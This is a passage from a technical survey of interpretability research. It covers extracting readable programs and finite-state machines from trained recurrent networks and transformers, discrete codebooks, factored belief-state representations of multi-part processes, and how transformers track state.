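MIPS first looks for a small network. Five numbers describe each candidate: the length of the hidden vector, and the width and depth of each of the two subnetworks that compute f and g. MIPS ranks the roughly 75 million combinations from smallest to largest, giving most weight to subnetwork depth, then to the length of the hidden vector, then to layer width. It trains five networks for each combination it tries, moving up the ranking in jumps until one of the five makes no errors on a test batch. Then it searches back towards smaller networks by repeatedly halving the interval.

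The number of hidden values often fits the task. For the task of outputting the number that arrived k steps earlier, the search found networks with k + 1 hidden values, enough to hold the current number and the k before it. But a short hidden vector does not guarantee a simple rule. For the parity of the last two symbols, the search found a network with a single hidden value but another layer 229 units wide.

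Even a small trained network has weights that look random, because many sets of weights give the same behaviour. Suppose that the hidden vector follows the linear rule h_t = Wh_{t−1} + Vx_t + b and that the output layer first computes Uh_t + c. For any invertible matrix A, a network with the hidden vector Ah and the weights AWA⁻¹, AV, Ab and UA⁻¹ gives exactly the same outputs. The random initial weights largely determine which of these networks training produces. MIPS therefore applies five *normalisers* in a fixed order:

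| Normaliser | What it does |
|---|---|
| Whitening | rescales the hidden vectors to the same spread in all directions, which makes the next step numerically stable |
| Jordan normal form | chooses coordinates in which each hidden value depends on as few others as possible |
| Toeplitz | uses the freedom that remains to simplify how the input enters |
| De-biasing | moves constants that have no effect on later steps into the output layer |
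| Quantisation | rounds weights that lie within 0.01 of a whole number |

If the update is not linear, MIPS computes W as though the nonlinear parts were absent.

Michaud and colleagues print two programs for the sum of the last five numbers, one without normalisers and one with them. Both have five variables and both are correct. Working through their update rules shows what each variable holds after the number x_t has arrived:

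| Variable | Without normalisers | With normalisers |
|---|---|---|
| a | 198 − x_{t−1} − x_{t−2} | x_t |
| b | x_t + 2x_{t−1} + x_{t−2} + x_{t−3} + x_{t−4} − 11 | x_{t−1} |
| c | x_{t−1} + x_{t−2} + x_{t−3} + x_{t−4} − 3 | x_{t−2} |
| d | 483 − (x_t + x_{t−1} + x_{t−2} + x_{t−3} + x_{t−4}) | x_{t−3} |
| e | x_{t−1} + x_{t−4} | x_{t−4} |
| Output | 483 − d | a + b + c + d + e |

The last five numbers can be recovered from either set of variables, so the states and their names are the same and only the code differs. Without normalisers, the next value of b is b − c − d − e + x + 480, from which a reader learns almost nothing. With them, the next value of b is a, and the program moves each number one place along a row of storage places at each step. The output rule becomes longer, because the first code already stored the finished sum in d, but the program as a whole is far easier to read.

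### Finding integers and bits in the hidden vectors

After simplifying the network, MIPS looks for discrete values in its hidden vectors. If the task involves integers, the vectors often lie on a *lattice*, a regular grid that may be stretched, tilted and shifted. MIPS has to find the grid even when the data cover only some of its points.

Michaud and colleagues explain their lattice finder with hidden vectors that consist of a single number. Suppose the network reaches the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The largest number that evenly divides all the differences between them is 1.5, so the grid has a spacing of 1.5. The values are then 1.5 × 1 + 0.2, 1.5 × 2 + 0.2, 1.5 × 4 + 0.2 and 1.5 × 5 + 0.2, and MIPS replaces them with the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5. The point for 3, at 4.7, is missing, but this does not affect the result.

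The finder could just as well have used 0, 1, 3 and 4 with an offset of 1.7, or counted in the opposite direction. This freedom probably explains the strange constants in many of the programs. For example, the program that repeats the current number x stores 99 − x and then outputs 99 minus the stored value.

In two dimensions, the finder uses the areas of parallelograms formed by the points instead of the differences between them. The greatest common divisor of these areas is the area of one grid cell, and the steps of the division give the cell's sides. Real hidden vectors are noisy, so the finder treats small remainders as zero. It tries several tolerances and keeps the grid that gives the shortest description of the data. If the update is linear, MIPS can read the grid directly from the weights, because an input x from k steps ago contributes W^k V x to the hidden vector. For the sum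 of the last two numbers, only V and WV are clearly nonzero, and they give the grid's two directions.

If the task involves bits, b bits appear as 2^b clusters. A cluster's position does not always show which bit string it stands for, so MIPS tries all (2^b)! ways of assigning strings to clusters, writes a program for each and keeps the shortest. This is the state assignment problem from circuit design, solved by brute force, except that MIPS minimizes program length instead of gate count. There are 24 assignments for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four. This may be why MIPS solved the parity of the last three symbols but failed on the parity of the last four.

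Each assignment turns f and g into tables of bits or integers, and MIPS then looks for formulas that reproduce the tables. For a Boolean table, it can always write a formula that lists the input combinations that give 1. If the result depends only on how many inputs are 1, it also writes a formula using the sum of the inputs and keeps the shorter of the two. For integers, it first tries a linear formula and then every expression of up to six symbols built from operations such as addition, multiplication, remainder and absolute value.

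The length of a rule depends partly on which formulas the search includes. In one task, the output is the parity of the number of steps so far at which both input symbols are 1. The shortest natural rule is a' = a XOR (b AND c), where a is the previous parity, a' is the new parity, and b and c are the inputs. MIPS does not try formulas of this form, so its program lists four separate combinations joined by OR.

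The extracted program for bitwise AND is longer than it needs to be. Its output should be 1 when both current symbols are 1, so a Moore machine needs only two states. The program has four: both symbols are 1, both are 0, they differ at the start or directly after two zeros, and they differ at any other time. The last three lead to identical outputs whatever follows, and the rule for one of the two bits that encode the state lists six combinations. Minimizing the machine first would have merged those three states.

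### The binary adder

In one task, the network receives two binary numbers, one digit of each per step, starting from the right, and outputs the digits of their sum. Ten thousand recorded hidden vectors formed four tight clusters at the corners of a parallelogram. MIPS interpreted these as two bits, a and b, and produced the rules

next a = b XOR c XOR d

next b = 1 if b + c + d > 1, and 0 otherwise

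output = a

where c and d are the incoming digits. Bit a is the output digit and bit b is the carry, which is 1 when at least two of the three bits b, c and d are 1. For 3 + 1, or 11 + 01 in binary, the program runs like this:

| Step | c | d | Carry before | Output a | Carry after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Read from the bottom up, the outputs are 100, which is 4. This is the *ripple-carry adder*, the method of addition taught at school.

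The choice among the 24 assignments affects how easy the rules are to read. Suppose the second bit, e, recorded whether the output digit and the carry differ. The pair (a, e) would identify the same four states, but the program would have to compute the carry as a XOR e before using it. The rule for a would be a XOR e XOR c XOR d, and the rule for e would be even longer. With the code that MIPS selected, neither rule uses the old value of a, so a reader can easily see that only the carry affects later digits.

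Michaud and colleagues translated this program by hand into Dafny, a programming language with an automated theorem prover, and proved that it adds every pair of ten-digit binary numbers correctly. The proof applies to the program and does not show that the network is correct on every input. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) likewise notes that its proofs about extracted controllers carry over to the neural controllers only under additional conditions.

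### Where MIPS succeeded and failed

MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. The journal version, *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), lists the kind of formula search each task requires, and the success rate varies greatly between them:

| Formula search | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 18 | 17 |
| Boolean | 15 | 10 |
| Other integer formulas | 27 | 5 |
| None expected to work | 2 | 0 |

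More than half of the tasks MIPS solved are linear, and many of these are closely related, such as summing the last two to seven numbers. MIPS solved addition modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8, and binary addition but not addition in bases 3 to 7. Michaud and colleagues had discarded any task on which training did not reach 100% accuracy, so the networks had learned all of these tasks and the failures occurred during extraction.

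The reported failures had two main causes. In some networks, noise and nonlinear distortion put a few hidden vectors at the wrong grid point. This happened in the task of computing the difference between the absolute values of the last two numbers. A person could still guess the formula from a table with a few wrong entries, but the search requires an exact match. Other networks, such as those trained to find which number has occurred most often, stored information in continuous values, so there was no grid or clusters to find.

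The paper also compares MIPS with GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model in January 2024, though the comparison is now only of historical interest. Working from examples, GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 of the tasks. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not, but failed on 11 that GPT-4 Turbo solved.

The networks usually encoded n integers linearly, each along its own direction, although the directions were not at right angles and the whole grid was shifted. They sometimes encoded n bits the same way, with clusters at the corners of a parallelogram or its higher-dimensional equivalent, but in other cases the clusters had no obvious arrangement.

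Michaud and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, though only as a possibility. If each integer has its own direction, the next layer can recover it with a weighted sum, even if the directions are skewed. Skewed codes work just as well as tidy ones and greatly outnumber them, so training usually ends with a skewed one. Bits often enter operations such as XOR, which a weighted sum cannot compute. The next layer has to be nonlinear anyway, so making bits easy to recover linearly helps less. If they are right, a change of coordinates will often make the code for integers readable. Bits may have no such directions, in which case interpreting the clusters requires the search over assignments.

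### Codes made discrete by design

Researchers can build discrete values into a network instead of looking for them after training. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) does this with transformers by giving each chosen layer a *codebook*, a list of learned vectors called codes. The network compares the layer's activations with every code, picks the k codes closest to them in direction, and passes on only the sum of those codes. Training then continues so that the network adapts to this restriction. Agents with categorical world models also use discrete codes by design.

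To test the method, Tamkin and colleagues built a random machine with 100 states, each with ten equally likely successors. They wrote each state as a two-digit number and trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next digit. With k = 1, some codes in the later feedforward layers became active only for one state. One code, for example, responded to the 0 in state 40. When such a code was active, the input was the corresponding state 97.1% of the time on average. For the best single unit, with its threshold set to detect the same number of cases, the figure was 70.5%.

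Tamkin and colleagues also replaced the active codes in all the relevant feedforward layers with those of another state, and the predictions shifted almost entirely to that state's. Changing a single layer, or only the attention layers, had a much smaller effect. The codes therefore help determine the predictions as well as label the states, although the network stores the same information in several places.

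Making the codes readable reduced accuracy. The original transformer generated valid transitions 96.77% of the time, compared with 63.65% for the model with readable codes. Allowing 128 codes at a time raised this to 95.82% but made the description much more complex. A version with codebooks only in its attention layers reached 96.39% with one code at a time (k = 1), but the analysis of states used the model that scored 63.65%.

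The task is also easier than it looks, because the last complete number in the input is the state. The network has to recognise two digits, whereas a parity network has to combine information from the whole input. The example shows that nameable states and readable units can occur without a short rule. The codes have clear meanings, but the machine's next-state table consists of 1,000 randomly chosen transitions, which take about 4,400 bits to specify in any code.

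On ordinary text, the codes resemble topics and word types more than states of a machine. Tamkin and colleagues found codes for months of the year and for football. When they replaced every active code in eight attention heads with a football code, the share of generated texts about football rose from 7.5% to 95%. When they inserted football codes but kept most of the other active codes, it rose only to 47.5%. Using codes lowered the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy at predicting the next word from 50.52% to 46.68%, about the level of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. The names given to codes can be misleading. One code that marked fighting was active on the word "the" but not on "quarrel" next to it, possibly because the network stores information at neighbouring words and retrieves it later.

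Later codebooks have similar limits. In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025), the word "entertainment" activates one code in a negative film review and another in a positive one. Average label purity, which measures how consistently a code goes with one label, was between 0.60 and 0.76, so many codes have no single clear meaning. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) compresses written reasoning into a sequence of discrete codes and trains a decoder to turn them back into text. Such a decoder can give each code a readable meaning, but it does not show the rule that determines which code comes next.

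### Programs from transformers

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) combines discreteness by design with the formula search used in MIPS. Its Discrete Transformer keeps every intermediate result as a separate number. Each attention head copies one number from one position, and each small feedforward module combines two numbers. During training, the choices of what to copy and combine gradually change from soft to all-or-nothing. After training, a program checks whether each attention head copies from a fixed distance or picks the largest or smallest recent value, and a search finds a formula for each feedforward module.

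The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with discrete values, compared with 21 for MIPS. The Discrete Transformer also handled five tasks with continuous values, such as an exponential moving average, which MIPS cannot represent. Zhang, Bi and colleagues had left out tasks whose rules their formula search could not express, so the high success rate applies only to tasks that suited the method. They also note that carrying a state along a sequence may require more layers as the sequence grows.

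One of their experiments shows that a short rule need not be the only one. For a simulated spring, the model normally learned

y_t = y_{t−1} − y_{t−2} + x_t

When they hid the two previous positions from it, it learned

y_t = −y_{t−3} + x_t + x_{t−1}

Substituting the first rule into itself gives the second, so both describe the same motion. Both are easy to read, but they use different stored values. A readable program that gives the right outputs may therefore differ from the computation inside a particular network.

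*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) extracts programs from transformers trained on one synthetic task each. RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. The paper reports that transformers that remain accurate on longer inputs often implement short RASP programs, but it leaves open whether language models, which learn many tasks at once, contain such programs. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) reports that programs could replace 30–40% of attention heads in language models without reducing question-answering performance. These programs describe where each head gets its information, which is only part of a next-state rule.

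## When a state divides into independent parts

Many short rules are possible because the state has parts. A state is *modular* to the extent that it splits into components, each of which the machine can update from the input, the component's own value and at most a few other components. In the strictest case, no component depends on any other, so the machine is equivalent to several smaller machines reading the same input in parallel. In a weaker case, the components form a *cascade*, an order in which each component depends only on the input, its own value and the components before it.

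A counter modulo 6 splits in the strict sense. Its six states correspond to pairs of smaller remainders:

| Ones so far, modulo 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| modulo 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| modulo 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

No pair occurs twice, so the pair identifies the state. When a 1 arrives, both small counters advance by one, and neither update depends on the other counter's value. Each remainder defines a partition of the states with Hartmanis's substitution property. The reduction in states grows quickly with the number of parts. A counter modulo 510,510 splits into counters modulo 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17, which have only 58 states in total.

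Even when the update splits into independent parts, the output can depend on both parts together. Suppose the counter must output whether the remainder is 3 or more. The pairs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 2) mean "yes", and (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) mean "no". An odd count therefore means "yes" when the second remainder is 0 or 2 and "no" when it is 1, while an even count gives the reverse. If each part has its own one-hot code, no single threshold unit can compute this output. With a one-hot code for all six states, an OR of the three "yes" states is enough.

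A counter modulo 4 cannot be split this way. On a long run of ones, it returns to its starting state every four steps. An independent two-state component can only stay in one state or alternate, so any number of them side by side repeat every two steps at most. To get a period of four, at least one component needs a cycle whose length is a multiple of four. That component has at least as many states as the whole counter, so the split saves no states.

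The counter does split into a cascade. The right-hand bit of its binary code updates independently of the left-hand bit, while the left-hand bit's update depends on the right-hand bit. Larger counters can combine independent parts with cascades. For example, a counter modulo 12 consists of independent counters modulo 3 and modulo 4, and the modulo 4 counter is a cascade of two bits.

### Every machine as a cascade

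Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved in the 1960s that a cascade of two kinds of component can simulate any finite state machine. One is the flip-flop, a single bit that each input either leaves unchanged, sets to 0 or sets to 1. The other is a machine that cannot be broken down further and whose inputs only rearrange its states. The simplest examples are counters modulo a prime number, but some machines need more complicated components. For example, no cascade of counters and flip-flops can simulate a machine that tracks the order of five objects as its inputs swap them, because no such cascade can reproduce the 60 even rearrangements of five objects.

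A parity counter with a reset symbol R, which returns the parity to even, shows how the two kinds work together. Its state is one bit, which a 1 flips and R sets to 0. The cascade splits these two updates between two components. The first, c, is the parity of all the ones so far, and R doesn't change it. The second, f, is a flip-flop that copies c whenever R arrives and isn't changed by ones. The parity since the last reset is c XOR f, just as the length of a trip is the odometer reading at the end minus the reading at the start.

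| Symbol read | c | f | Parity since the last reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| R | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The cascade has four states, although the minimal machine has two, and each of the machine's states corresponds to two states of the cascade.

The theorem guarantees that a cascade exists and determines which indivisible rearranging components it must contain. In the worst case, however, the size of the cascade grows exponentially with the number of states in the original machine. The components may not be independent, since each can depend on all those before it, and they may not mean anything to a person. The theorem also covers machines with random tables, so we learn little about a particular network from knowing that a cascade exists. A useful claim of modularity has to state how many components there are, how large they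 are and which of them depend on which.

### Belief states and their geometry

In these examples, the input determines the state exactly. A network that predicts a random source usually cannot work out which hidden state the source is in. It can at best keep a belief state, a probability for each possibility, and update it after every symbol. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write the update as

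η' = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

η is the row of current probabilities and x is the latest symbol. The entry of T⁽ˣ⁾ in row i and column j is the probability that a source in state i emits x and moves to state j. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the new entries, and dividing by that total makes them sum to 1 again.

As an example, take a source with two hidden states, A and B. From A it always emits a 1, and then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability. From B it either emits a 1 and stays or emits a 0 and moves to A, again with equal probability. An observer who starts with a probability of 1/2 for each state and reads 1, 1, 0, 1 updates as follows:

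| Symbol read | Weight of A | Weight of B | New probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0 | 3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The two weights in each row add up to the probability that the observer had assigned to the symbol. After a 0, the observer knows that the source is in A. After a 0 and then n ones, the probability of B is n/(n + 1). The next symbol is 0 with half that probability, so the prediction is different for every n, and no finite-state machine can predict the source exactly, even though the source has only two states.

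Belief states can be drawn as points on a line segment when there are two hidden states, or in a triangle when there are three. Each corner of the triangle represents certainty about one state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues asked whether trained transformers reproduce this arrangement. They used Mess3, a source with three hidden states whose symbols are noisy signs of the current state. Its reachable belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

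They trained a transformer on sequences from this source and recorded its *residual stream*, the list of 64 numbers at each position to which every layer adds its results. They then used linear regression to look for a flat projection of these numbers that matched the correct beliefs, and found the fractal in the final layer. The fractal emerged gradually during training and also appeared in the 80% of inputs not used in the regression. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, so the method does not produce a fractal from arbitrary data.

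Mess3 is a weak test of one part of the theory because distances between beliefs about its hidden state closely follow distances between predictions for the next symbol. A network trained to predict that symbol might store only the prediction. With some other sources, two histories can lead to the same next-symbol prediction but different belief states. Suppose a source repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit, and an observer starts without knowing the position in the pattern. After 01, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the one after it is always 0. After 10, the next symbol is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after it is 1 with probability 3/4.

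Shai, Marzen and colleagues tested such a case with a source that emits two random bits and then their XOR. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. The final layer did not represent the geometry of these states, but the activations of all layers together did. Distances between belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations (R² = 0.95), while distances between next-symbol predictions accounted for 31%. The final layer can discard distinctions that are not needed to predict the next symbol, which would explain why the earlier layers were needed.

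All histories of the XOR source fall into 36 classes, so a finite state machine can track the source exactly. The two-state source above and Mess3 have infinitely many belief states, and a network that represents the geometry of these states holds a continuous quantity, even though each source is discrete.

### Beliefs about independent parts

Suppose an observer watches two copies of the two-state source run side by side and sees both symbols at each step. The pair has four joint states. If the observer assigns B a probability of 2/3 in one copy and 3/4 in the other, the joint probabilities are 1/2, 1/6, 1/4 and 1/12. Representing an arbitrary belief about the four states takes three numbers, since the probabilities must sum to 1. Here two numbers are enough, because 2/3 and 3/4 determine all four probabilities, and each can be updated from its own copy's symbol.

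A *factored code* stores one belief per part. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, compare it with a *joint code* for N parts whose states need d₁, …, d_N numbers:

joint code: d₁ × d₂ × … × d_N − 1 dimensions

factored code: (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1) dimensions

The subtractions are there because probabilities must sum to 1. The formulas give three and two dimensions for the two copies, and five and three for the modulo-6 counter.

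The factored code loses no information if the parts start out independent and remain independent once the observer has seen the symbol, a property called *conditional independence*. The parts may still influence each other through the symbols they emit. If one part's symbol changes how another part moves, an observer that sees the symbol can account for this and update its belief about each part separately.

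To find out which code networks learn, Shai and colleagues combined three Mess3 sources with two sources called Bloch Walks, which have no finite set of hidden states but whose beliefs also vary in two dimensions. At every step they converted the five emitted symbols into one of 432 tokens, so a token's number did not show that it had parts. The joint code would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions and the factored code 10.

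A four-layer transformer with a residual stream of 120 numbers was trained on sequences of eight tokens. Training reduced the number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variation in its final activations from about 100 to 11. A joint code would have needed 135, more than the residual stream could hold. A transformer with a residual stream of 480 numbers had enough room for a joint code but still used far fewer than 135 dimensions.

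The parts also occupied nearly separate subspaces. Shai and colleagues varied the symbols of one source at a time, keeping the other four fixed, and counted the dimensions the activations covered. The five counts added to 14, while all the activations together covered 12 dimensions. If the subspaces had shared many directions, the sum would have been much larger than the total. In another experiment, each source depended on the symbols of the one before it in a chain. The network again used about 10 dimensions, as conditional independence predicts.

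The output layer may explain some of this result. If the parts are independent, a token's probability is the product of the probabilities of its five symbols, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms. A transformer's output layer gives each token a score that is a weighted sum of the final activations, and the predictions are accurate only if these scores equal the logarithms up to an added constant. Apart from that constant, the scores then vary in only 12 dimensions, two for each source with three symbols and three for each source with four. A final layer with a separate contribution from each part suits this output, regardless of how the earlier layers compute the beliefs.

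The experiment also cannot separate beliefs from immediate predictions, because each source's next-symbol probabilities determine its belief. Unlike the final layer, the learned input table that turns tokens into vectors provides evidence that the network discovered the parts from their statistics. The table had about 12 significant dimensions and already sorted the 432 tokens by their five hidden symbols.

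The results for recurrent networks were less clear. Shai and colleagues could read all five beliefs from simple recurrent networks and LSTMs with linear regression. In a simple network with 32 units, 10 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in activations, but with 64 units it took about 16, and an LSTM's activations were spread across more dimensions even with 32 units. A simple network with 256 units had enough room for the joint code, but the number of dimensions it used was still much closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

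### Parts that are not quite independent

Noise can link beliefs about parts that have no effect on each other. Suppose two hidden bits are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of each other. A token shows both bits correctly with probability 1/2 and is otherwise a random pair. After the token 11, the pair (1, 1) has probability 5/8 and the other three pairs have 1/8 each. Each bit is 1 with probability 3/4, but multiplying these two probabilities gives 9/16 for (1, 1) instead of 10/16. A factored code cannot store this correlation, which arises because the token was either right about both bits or uninformative about both.

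Shai and colleagues applied the same kind of noise to their five sources, replacing up to half of the tokens at random. At every noise level, the transformer's activations occupied about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and later the transformer added dimensions and improved its predictions. When at most 5% of tokens were replaced, the activations stayed close to the factored code. At 10% and above, they ended up with more dimensions but still resembled the factored code more than the joint one.

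Shai and colleagues interpret this as a built-in preference for factored codes. The early phase shows that the network finds such a code quickly, but there may be a simpler explanation. Separate beliefs probably account for most of the achievable improvement, so a network that learns gradually may pick them up first without any preference for factored codes. The networks with abundant capacity are better evidence of a preference, though the output layer's requirements also affect those networks.

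### Agents that influence each other

In a conversation or a game, each participant's actions become the other's input. *Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to this case by modeling each agent as a *transducer*, a machine that reads an input, emits an output and changes its state, with fixed probabilities for each combination.

Let agent T have |R| states, and let agent U have |S| states and |X| possible actions. An observer who sees both agents' actions at each step needs

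joint code: |R| × |S| × |X| − 1 dimensions

factored code: |R| + |S| × |X| − 2 dimensions

The number of dimensions depends on the number of actions because the code must keep U's latest action until T has read it. U's part therefore represents both its state and the waiting action. If both agents have three states and U has three actions, the joint code needs 26 dimensions. The factored code needs 10, with two for T and eight for U.

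Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that *any* process with two streams of symbols can be described as two agents in a loop, so such a description is not evidence that the process really contains two agents. The description is informative only if the agents are small, because otherwise the factored code saves little.

In their main experiment, Ehrlich and colleagues connected a three-state Mess3 agent to an agent with two states and two actions, and trained a transformer on the combined actions. After training, a linear probe (a regression from activations to beliefs) recovered both beliefs with R² of at least 0.992 on held-out sequences. This score needs a baseline because the sequences were only eight tokens long. When the agents' roles were swapped, a probe on the untrained transformer already reached at least 0.83 for both beliefs. Across the two arrangements, training reduced the unexplained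 variation by a factor of 40 to 280.

They next tested whether the network uses these beliefs. In the final layer, they replaced the belief about one agent with the belief from another sequence and left the other activations unchanged. If the network uses the beliefs, its output should then match the exact prediction for one changed and one unchanged belief. The replacement closed about 98% of the gap between the original prediction and this target. Blending two beliefs produced the corresponding intermediate predictions, even when no actual sequence would lead to the blended belief.

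The direction of the patch mattered a great deal. Ehrlich and colleagues wrote in the new belief using a map they had fitted from beliefs to activations. They report that the probes, which map from activations to beliefs, sometimes rely on directions along which activations vary little, and which correlate with the belief but hardly affect the output.

Patching failed for two loops, both of which contained the two-state source from the worked example as an agent. In all the other systems tested, patching closed at least 96% of the gap.

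| Loop | Belief replaced | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Mess3 as T, two-state source as U | Mess3 | 74% |
| | two-state source | 90% |
| Two-state source as T, Mess3 as U | two-state source | 69% |
| | Mess3 | −41% |

The negative value means the patch moved the output further from its target than no patch did. Removing the part of the patch that overlapped with the other agent's subspace raised the value only to 14%. Other systems had similar overlap and could be patched, so overlap does not explain the failures, and their cause is unknown. A process can therefore have beliefs that factor in theory even if we cannot change them one at a time in the network.

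As the number of agents grows, a factored code needs far fewer dimensions than a joint one. Ehrlich and colleagues built a game of "telephone" in which each of N agents receives the previous agent's message. A joint code needs 9ᴺ − 1 dimensions and a factored code needs 8N, which for five agents is 59,048 against 40. Most of the variation lies in fewer dimensions, so they compared the networks with exact beliefs by counting the dimensions needed to capture 95% of it. For three to five agents, the networks were within one dimension of the factored beliefs, whereas the joint beliefs needed 19, 52 and 124 dimensions.

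All this assumes the observer sees every agent's actions. If one agent's actions are hidden, the observer must average over what they might have been, and each possible action would have changed both agents' states. The observer's beliefs about the two agents then become linked, as they did with the noisy tokens. Ehrlich and colleagues call this *coarse-graining*. In the pairs of five-state agents they constructed, exact beliefs took 8 dimensions when both agents' actions were visible and about 22 when one agent's actions were hidden.

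Trained transformers changed in the same direction. Capturing 95% of the variation took an average of 16 dimensions with both agents in view and 27 or 28 with one hidden. The number rose in all ten comparisons, though once by only two. At a threshold of 80%, there was no consistent difference. When nothing was hidden, the networks also used about twice as many dimensions as the exact beliefs, so their dimension count is only a rough guide to the size of the belief code.

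### Finding the parts of a given machine

In these experiments the researchers built the process from parts and then looked for those parts in the network. In *From monoliths to modules*, Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025) address the reverse problem of splitting a large machine whose components nobody has specified. They work with transducers connected in a network without loops. Combining two transducers is straightforward. The combined state is the pair of their states, and the probability of a joint move is the product of the separate probabilities.

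Splitting relies on the order of cause and effect. A transducer can produce an output from past and present inputs but not future ones. Suppose one stream of random bits copies another with a delay of one step. A transducer can produce the copy from the original by remembering one bit, but it cannot produce the original from the copy because it would need the copy's next bit. The arrow in a diagram of the parts must therefore run from the original to the copy.

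Boyd and colleagues turn this idea into two measures, *intransducibility* and *acausality*. Intransducibility detects when no transducer could generate a given set of variables from the others. It requires access to the hidden states, whereas acausality needs only the visible signals. The aim is a sparse network in which each part updates its own beliefs from the few signals relevant to it.

This test gives a yes-or-no answer only if there are no feedback loops. If there are, Ehrlich and colleagues' theorem guarantees that some division into two agents exists, and the question becomes how much smaller the parts are than the whole. The same process may also divide in several ways, and it is not known which division a trained network would adopt.

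### From small synthetic processes to large models

All of these experiments used data from small processes with known parts, so the researchers could calculate the correct belief after every sequence and use it as a regression target. Nobody has a list of the hidden states behind ordinary text. Ehrlich and colleagues see methods for finding beliefs without a known answer as the crucial next step towards pretrained language models. They suggest sparse dictionary learning, which describes each activation as a combination of a few directions from a larger learned set.

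Even when the parts are known, storing them in separate subspaces does not prove that separate circuits update them. Suppose a recurrent network stores the remainder modulo 2 in one subspace and the remainder modulo 3 in another. It might update each remainder without using the other, or it might have six intermediate units, one for each pair of remainders, that each write both new values. Both designs would produce the same hidden vectors, so probing those vectors or counting their dimensions would give the same results.

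Replacing one remainder would not tell the designs apart either, since all six pairs are valid states and the six-unit network has an entry for each. Damaging the intermediate units would tell them apart. If one of the six units fails, both remainders go wrong, but only in one state. If the modulo-3 circuit in the divided network is damaged, the parity stays correct in every state. Another test is to leave some combinations of parts out of the training data, because separate circuits should handle them and a table should not.

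Ehrlich and colleagues patched even later in the computation, at the last layer and last position, after which the network only had to produce its output. Their patches are good evidence that the output depends on each belief separately, but they did not test how the network computes the next belief.

Laura Driscoll, Krishna Shenoy and David Sussillo applied this kind of damage to recurrent networks trained on many tasks at once. Their 2024 study, *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, found that several tasks shared patterns of movement in the hidden vectors, such as attractors and rotations. For example, tasks that required remembering an angle used the same ring-shaped attractor. When the units could take only positive values, clusters of units carried out these motifs, and disabling a cluster caused specific failures. This is closer to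 evidence of separate circuits, but the motifs are computations that different tasks reuse, rather than parts of a single state that a network tracks at the same time.

The evidence from pretrained language models is indirect. Ehrlich and colleagues cite Zhu and colleagues (2024), who found that linear probes on a model's attention heads could recover the beliefs of both a story's protagonist and an observer who sees everything. This fits a code with a separate part for each agent, but probes can also read two quantities accurately when their subspaces overlap. Ehrlich and colleagues also cite Pereira and Zuidema (2026), who report that transformers can encode a puzzle's state faithfully and still fail to maintain it while reasoning through the puzzle, so a model may not reliably update even a state that can be read from it. Restoring the earlier representation recovered some of the lost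 performance.

Shai and colleagues argue that large models should be under extreme pressure to factor, because no residual stream could hold a joint code for everything that a text describes. A complete joint code is therefore very unlikely, but the parts in a large model may still not be independent. Text leaves out most of what its characters see and do, and in the two-agent experiments, hidden actions made the separate beliefs depend on each other. So a large model might store some parts separately and others jointly, and lose some accuracy by ignoring many of the connections between them.

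## State in transformers and linear recurrent models

The transformers in the previous section encoded accurate beliefs after every symbol without updating a single hidden vector from one symbol to the next. A transformer's residual stream holds a separate vector for each position. In each layer, attention gathers information from earlier positions, and a feedforward step then processes each position separately. Information can move to later positions and higher layers, but never from a high layer at one position to a lower layer at the next.

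If a transformer updated a state one symbol at a time, each update would have to happen one layer above the previous one, because it needs that update's result. A model with 12 layers could handle only about 12 symbols this way. For longer inputs, it has to recompute the current state from the whole input, using a method that takes fewer layers than there are symbols.

Three rounds are enough to compute the parity of eight bits. Each round combines neighbouring bits in pairs with exclusive-or. For the input 10110110, the first round gives 1011, the second gives 10, and the third gives 1, so the number of ones is odd. Doubling the length of the input adds only one round.

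Outputting the parity after every symbol requires a separate result at each position. In the first round, each position combines its bit with the bit one place to the left. In the second round, it combines its result with the one from two places to the left, and in the third, with the one from four places to the left. A position with nothing that far to its left keeps its value.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
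|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
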